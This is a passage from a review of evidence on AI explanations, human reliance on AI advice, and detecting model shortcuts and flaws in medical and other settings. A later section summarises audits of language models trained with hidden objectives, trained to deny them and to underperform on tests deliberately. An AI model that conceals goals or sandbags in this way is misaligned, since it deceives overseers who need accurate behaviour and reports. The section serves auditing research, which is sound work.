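The finding about explanations is less certain than the overall averages because it partly compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants. But a newer analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is consistent with it. People did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

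An average effect can hide the fact that some explanations help and others harm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. An intervention, such as an explanation, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so this literature provides little evidence about professionals.

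### What people say and what they do

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The link is real but weak, as explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation doesn't show whether people relied on the systems more or whether that trust was justified.

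How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Trust is a general opinion of the system, while reliance is a series of decisions about particular cases. A doctor who thinks highly of a model may still overrule it for a patient she knows well. Another doctor may distrust the model but follow it because her hospital expects her to or because she has no time to check its output.

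In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the visible two-input model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-input black box, but they followed both equally closely. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar pattern. AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further.

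If people's opinions of explanations were a good guide to quality, people should at least prefer a useful explanation to an empty one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. When players made a wrong move during practice, a program recommended the best one. One group also got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Another got a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no new information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got no explanations.

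The players then solved new puzzles without help. Their scores combined speed with the number of moves they tried:

| Explanations during practice | Average test score | Equivalent for a puzzle solved in two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.129 | 30 seconds |
| None | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Empty | 0.102 | 48 seconds |

Players who received useful explanations did significantly better than those who received empty ones. But the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and players did not rate the useful explanations as more explanatory than the empty ones, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in learning.

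Shymanski and colleagues also expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but their data did not support this. With only about 30 survey responses per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The researchers also discarded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, which makes the scores less certain. They cite a small earlier study of a nutrition app in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

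### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether to check an AI's answer, depending on how much effort it takes and what they stand to gain. Many explanations take about as long to check as doing the whole task, so people have little reason to check them. Many other researchers have attributed over-reliance on AI to mental shortcuts that people can't easily avoid.

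They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted the route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so checking the route was much easier than solving a big maze.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not measurably reduce over-reliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and people's accuracy also rose. (The estimated reduction was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76, measured as a coefficient in a statistical model, not in percentage points.) When the explanation gave the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", people relied on wrong suggestions as much as they did with no explanation.

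The researchers then made mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group is tiny, but the result suggests people rarely follow an AI they can see is wrong.

People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent more at the lower one.

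A maze is an unusually favourable case, because an unbroken route proves that the exit is right. Most explanations of predictions offer no such proof. A loan officer can read in a second that income added 0.25 to an applicant's score, but she would still have to assess the application herself to judge whether the applicant will repay. The experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify, but many uses of LIME and SHAP don't meet this condition.

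Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which these measures reduced over-reliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants performed best in the conditions they trusted least, which is another reason not to judge a design by how much people trust it.

### Evidence behind a language model's answer

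Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that such arguments did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy. People took longer to decide and followed the AI's predictions more often, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

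An alternative is to show people the material behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group saw only the verdict and certainty, a second also got the model's reasons for its verdict, and a third got its reasons for being certain or uncertain. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used. For each claim, they chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

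| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People in all three groups distinguished right from wrong verdicts about equally well, and the small differences between groups could be due to chance. They said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%.

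Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% did so. Placing the documents next to the verdict made them easier to check, which fits the maze results. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking, since 83% of people without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

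The experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance, because no group had to work without them. Participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The researchers had told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a good source. A model that selected one-sided documents could mislead such readers without generating any false statements.

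Warren and colleagues also report that, overall, people who trusted the AI more followed it more, with a correlation of 0.425, but they report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Combining groups can reverse a correlation only if the groups differ substantially in average trust and reliance, and these groups did not differ significantly in either. At least one of the figures is probably wrong, so the study is poor evidence about how trust relates to reliance.

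For predictions about people, the nearest equivalent to a source document may be a similar past case with a known outcome. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared such examples with highlighted inputs on two tasks, using simple classifiers. Only the examples improved people's performance. A loan officer could check a recommendation against what happened with similar borrowers, although a few past cases are weak evidence about the next one.

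### A trial in ordinary work

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and used people who had never seen the system. A professional who works with a model for months can learn where it fails, but can also stop paying attention. A trial that measured only patient outcomes would not show which had happened, so a trial of reliance has to record what professionals do with each recommendation.

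Breast screening would suit such a trial, because biopsies and later scans show which recommendations were right. Researchers could randomly assign radiologists to three groups. The first would get the AI's recommendation and its confidence, the second would also get an explanation, and the third would get similar past scans with confirmed diagnoses. Randomizing radiologists would be better than randomizing scans, because a radiologist who learned about a weakness in the AI from an explanation would remember it when reading other scans. All groups should read the same number of scans, to avoid the imbalance that undermined the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues.

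On a random sample of scans, the radiologists would record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This would show whether the advice had changed their minds, without altering how they read the other scans.

The trial would have to be large, because over-reliance can only be measured when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of scans, and explanations reduce the share of wrong recommendations that radiologists accept from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need about 350 wrong recommendations, or about 7,000 scans. In practice, each group would need more, because decisions by the same radiologist tend to be alike. The researchers would also have to count how often each group rejected correct recommendations, since radiologists who rejected every recommendation would show no over-reliance.

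## Does reliability require interpretability?

A radiologist who rejects a bad recommendation corrects the error on one scan. If the model gives bad recommendations for a systematic reason, such as a shortcut, its developers need to find that reason before release. A held-out test often won't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the held-out cases too.

Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces. People could discover this by changing the conditions, without knowing anything about his brain. The dispute over reliability is largely about whether developers can always find a model's shortcuts this way, without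 knowing how the model works internally.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

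Their reason came from another method in the project, which learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, it would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

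Suppose 11% of all patients die but only 5% of asthmatics do, because asthmatics receive intensive care. Without it, their risk would be 15%. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics will look accurate on held-out patients, who received the same care, and at any other hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. Changing the prediction to 15% would make the test score worse.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing the asthma input. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received extra care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

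Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 inputs on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but the researchers could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended checking this before editing the model.

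The case is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a fault that accuracy tests on existing records would miss. But someone had to know already that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a false rule that sounded plausible might have survived. A tester could also have found this rule without reading the model, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. The tester could have repeated this for all 46 inputs, even on a neural network, but a doctor would still have had to judge which results were wrong.

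### Marks on images

That approach doesn't work on photographs, because changing one pixel at a time reveals little. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps to compare two classifiers that both scored well on a standard collection of 9,963 images. To recognise horses, a deep network relied on the horse and rider, while an older type of classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier stopped recognising the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, that classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

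Studying thousands of heatmaps one by one takes too long, so the researchers also used software to group similar ones. The grouping revealed that the deep network also relied on a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make their pictures square, which was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal flaws nobody suspected.

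Testing chest X-ray models on images from new hospitals revealed the failure, and explanations helped find its cause. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors. The training data for those detectors took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources helped predict the disease. The copies did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from a region of Spain.

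Heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped markers between images. Swapping in a marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that tests at new hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. In both of their data sets, for example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. A detector that relied on positioning would pass the external test but fail at a hospital that positions everyone alike. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports using it alongside external tests, but it doesn't show that heatmaps would catch the shortcuts those tests miss.

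Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. These are properties of the whole image, so a map of important regions is unlikely to reveal them.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build on models that others have trained without labels, and a shortcut in such a model can affect everything built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a model that had learned to match medical images with their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases. But it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative test images (40%) from the more varied of two sources. An explanation method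 showed that the underlying model treated X-rays as similar when both had text printed on them. Counting errors separately for each source would also have exposed the problem, but only to someone who knew where each image came from.

Their second example is a model for factory inspection that compared photos of products with photos of defect-free ones. It missed 4% of defects in testing. Explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to better software for shrinking the photos, which smoothed out this detail, the model missed 26% of defects. When they blurred every photo first, the switch hardly affected performance.

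Few testers would think to try different resizing software, but here the explanation gave the researchers a reason to worry about fine detail. Explanations can therefore improve stress tests by suggesting what to change.

### Planted shortcuts

Success stories don't show how many shortcuts the same methods missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this by planting shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photos of dogs. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of them to the label paired with that shortcut.

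When an image contained the tag, heatmaps highlighted it for flawed models, but often for sound models too. They did not reliably reveal the blur.

The researchers imitated a user who doesn't suspect the tag by comparing heatmaps from flawed and sound models on images without the tag. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert such a user. This evidence is ambiguous, because the heatmaps from flawed and sound models did differ. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four heatmap methods, which the researchers describe as weak. However, a real user would have no sound model to compare with.

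Their experiment with 200 people is more direct. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, with warning |
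|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were more hesitant about the flawed model but did not reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to an idea that the user names in advance. Hesitation could still be useful if it led people to run more tests. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

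### Audits that use only queries

An auditor can also learn what a model does by asking for predictions about invented patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra do this with 32 models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. They had planted one of three flaws in each of 24 models: an underestimated risk for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

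GPT-6 Astra could run code and request predictions, but could not see inside the models. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these kinds of flaws found all 24 flaws.

The language model also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these failures described real but small quirks, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it listed more problems for models without a planted flaw, an average of 17 per run, so a long list did not indicate a bad model.

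Odd patterns can also be noise. Of the 601 unexpected relationships GPT-6 Astra listed in the unaltered models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. This is a reason to investigate a pattern like the one for chest pain before assuming it reflects better care.

Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a case closer to the asthma rule. The researchers simulated patients with brain haemorrhages and trained a network on records that omitted some deaths among women farmers over 65. The network would have looked accurate on held-out records with the same omission. GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six runs in which it could use code, and did as well with only the network's predictions as with its weights.

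For models with a few dozen meaningful inputs, then, an auditor may learn what matters without looking inside them. But in both experiments GPT-6 Astra was told what kinds of problem to look for, so the results don't show how well it would find a kind it hadn't been told about.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

A language model has no short list of inputs to vary. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see who can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to such a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found its hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much difference access makes. *AuditBench* also describes a similar exercise in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models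 that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and also trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each run. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool:

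| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

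The honesty tool was harmful because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered the rate by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

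Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a clear difference in one case. The agent noticed that a model was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. With two of the tools that used only the model's outputs, it noticed the bias in 15 of 16.

These results are evidence against the tools as this agent used them. The agent sometimes had the right clue and failed to follow it up, and a more capable agent might do better. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than problems that arise by accident in ordinary training.

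Inspecting a model's internals has worked better when auditors already know roughly what they are looking for. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations matched or beat the best output-only method on two of three tasks that required uncovering a secret. One model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had information about the user's gender but refused to acknowledge it, while its activations clearly indicated "female". The auditor in that study received some information about the secret in advance.

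Audits that use only a model's outputs seem to depend on those outputs revealing the problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical language models and found that such audits succeeded more often when a model expressed its bias more openly (correlation 0.79). This supports Amodei's argument for looking inside models that might conceal something. But in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools for looking inside models were least useful on the models trained most strongly to conceal.

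### What each check catches

No single check would have caught every failure described above:

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Memorised training cases | Any shortcut that the held-out cases share |
| Data from new places | Marks that differ between hospitals | Patient positioning that predicts disease in both places; the asthma rule |
| Stress test | Anything the tester thinks of changing | A change nobody thinks of, such as new resizing software |
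| Monitoring in use | Failures nobody foresaw | Failures whose outcomes never reach the developer |
| Reading the model or an explanation | A rule that an expert recognises as wrong | A false rule that sounds plausible; a blurred background |

Stress tests are easy to run once someone suspects a problem. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs partly from chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. When researchers left out images with drains, performance fell. But a test that reveals a failure doesn't show its cause. Barez and colleagues note that finding a prompt that defeats a language model's safeguards doesn't indicate which part failed or how to repair it.

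Monitoring doesn't require anyone to guess the problem in advance, but people may be harmed before it raises an alarm. Suppose a hospital sends 50 asthmatics home because its model predicts a 5% risk of death, while the true risk at home is 15%. An alarm that goes off at six deaths has a 78% chance of detecting the problem. By the time all 50 outcomes are known, an average of seven or eight patients will have died, instead of the two or three the model predicted.

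The hospital would also have to count asthmatics separately. If it ran the same check on 46 groups of 50 patients, one for each input, it could expect one or two false alarms even if the model were right about every group. The hospital could find the error without any deaths by reading the asthma rule before it used the model.

### A fair comparison

Experiments so far have not settled whether interpretability adds anything to good testing. One difficulty, as *Pando* (2026) explains, is that auditors who look inside a model may do better only because they also ask it better questions. Researchers should therefore give every auditor the same record of questions and answers, and measure what the internal information adds.

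A contest to test whether explanations help auditors find unannounced planted faults would therefore need three groups. The first would run only accuracy tests, including tests on data from new places. The second could also query the model freely, and the third would also have explanations or access to the model's internals. Comparing the first two groups would show how much it helps to learn how the model behaves, and comparing the last two would show how much it helps to look inside it.

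Some models should have no planted flaw, so that researchers can count false alarms. Each group would need to audit about 80 flawed models to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80%.

Some of the flaws should resemble the asthma rule, where the available records support the model's mistake. The researchers should report results for these flaws separately, because more accuracy tests on such records would not reveal them.
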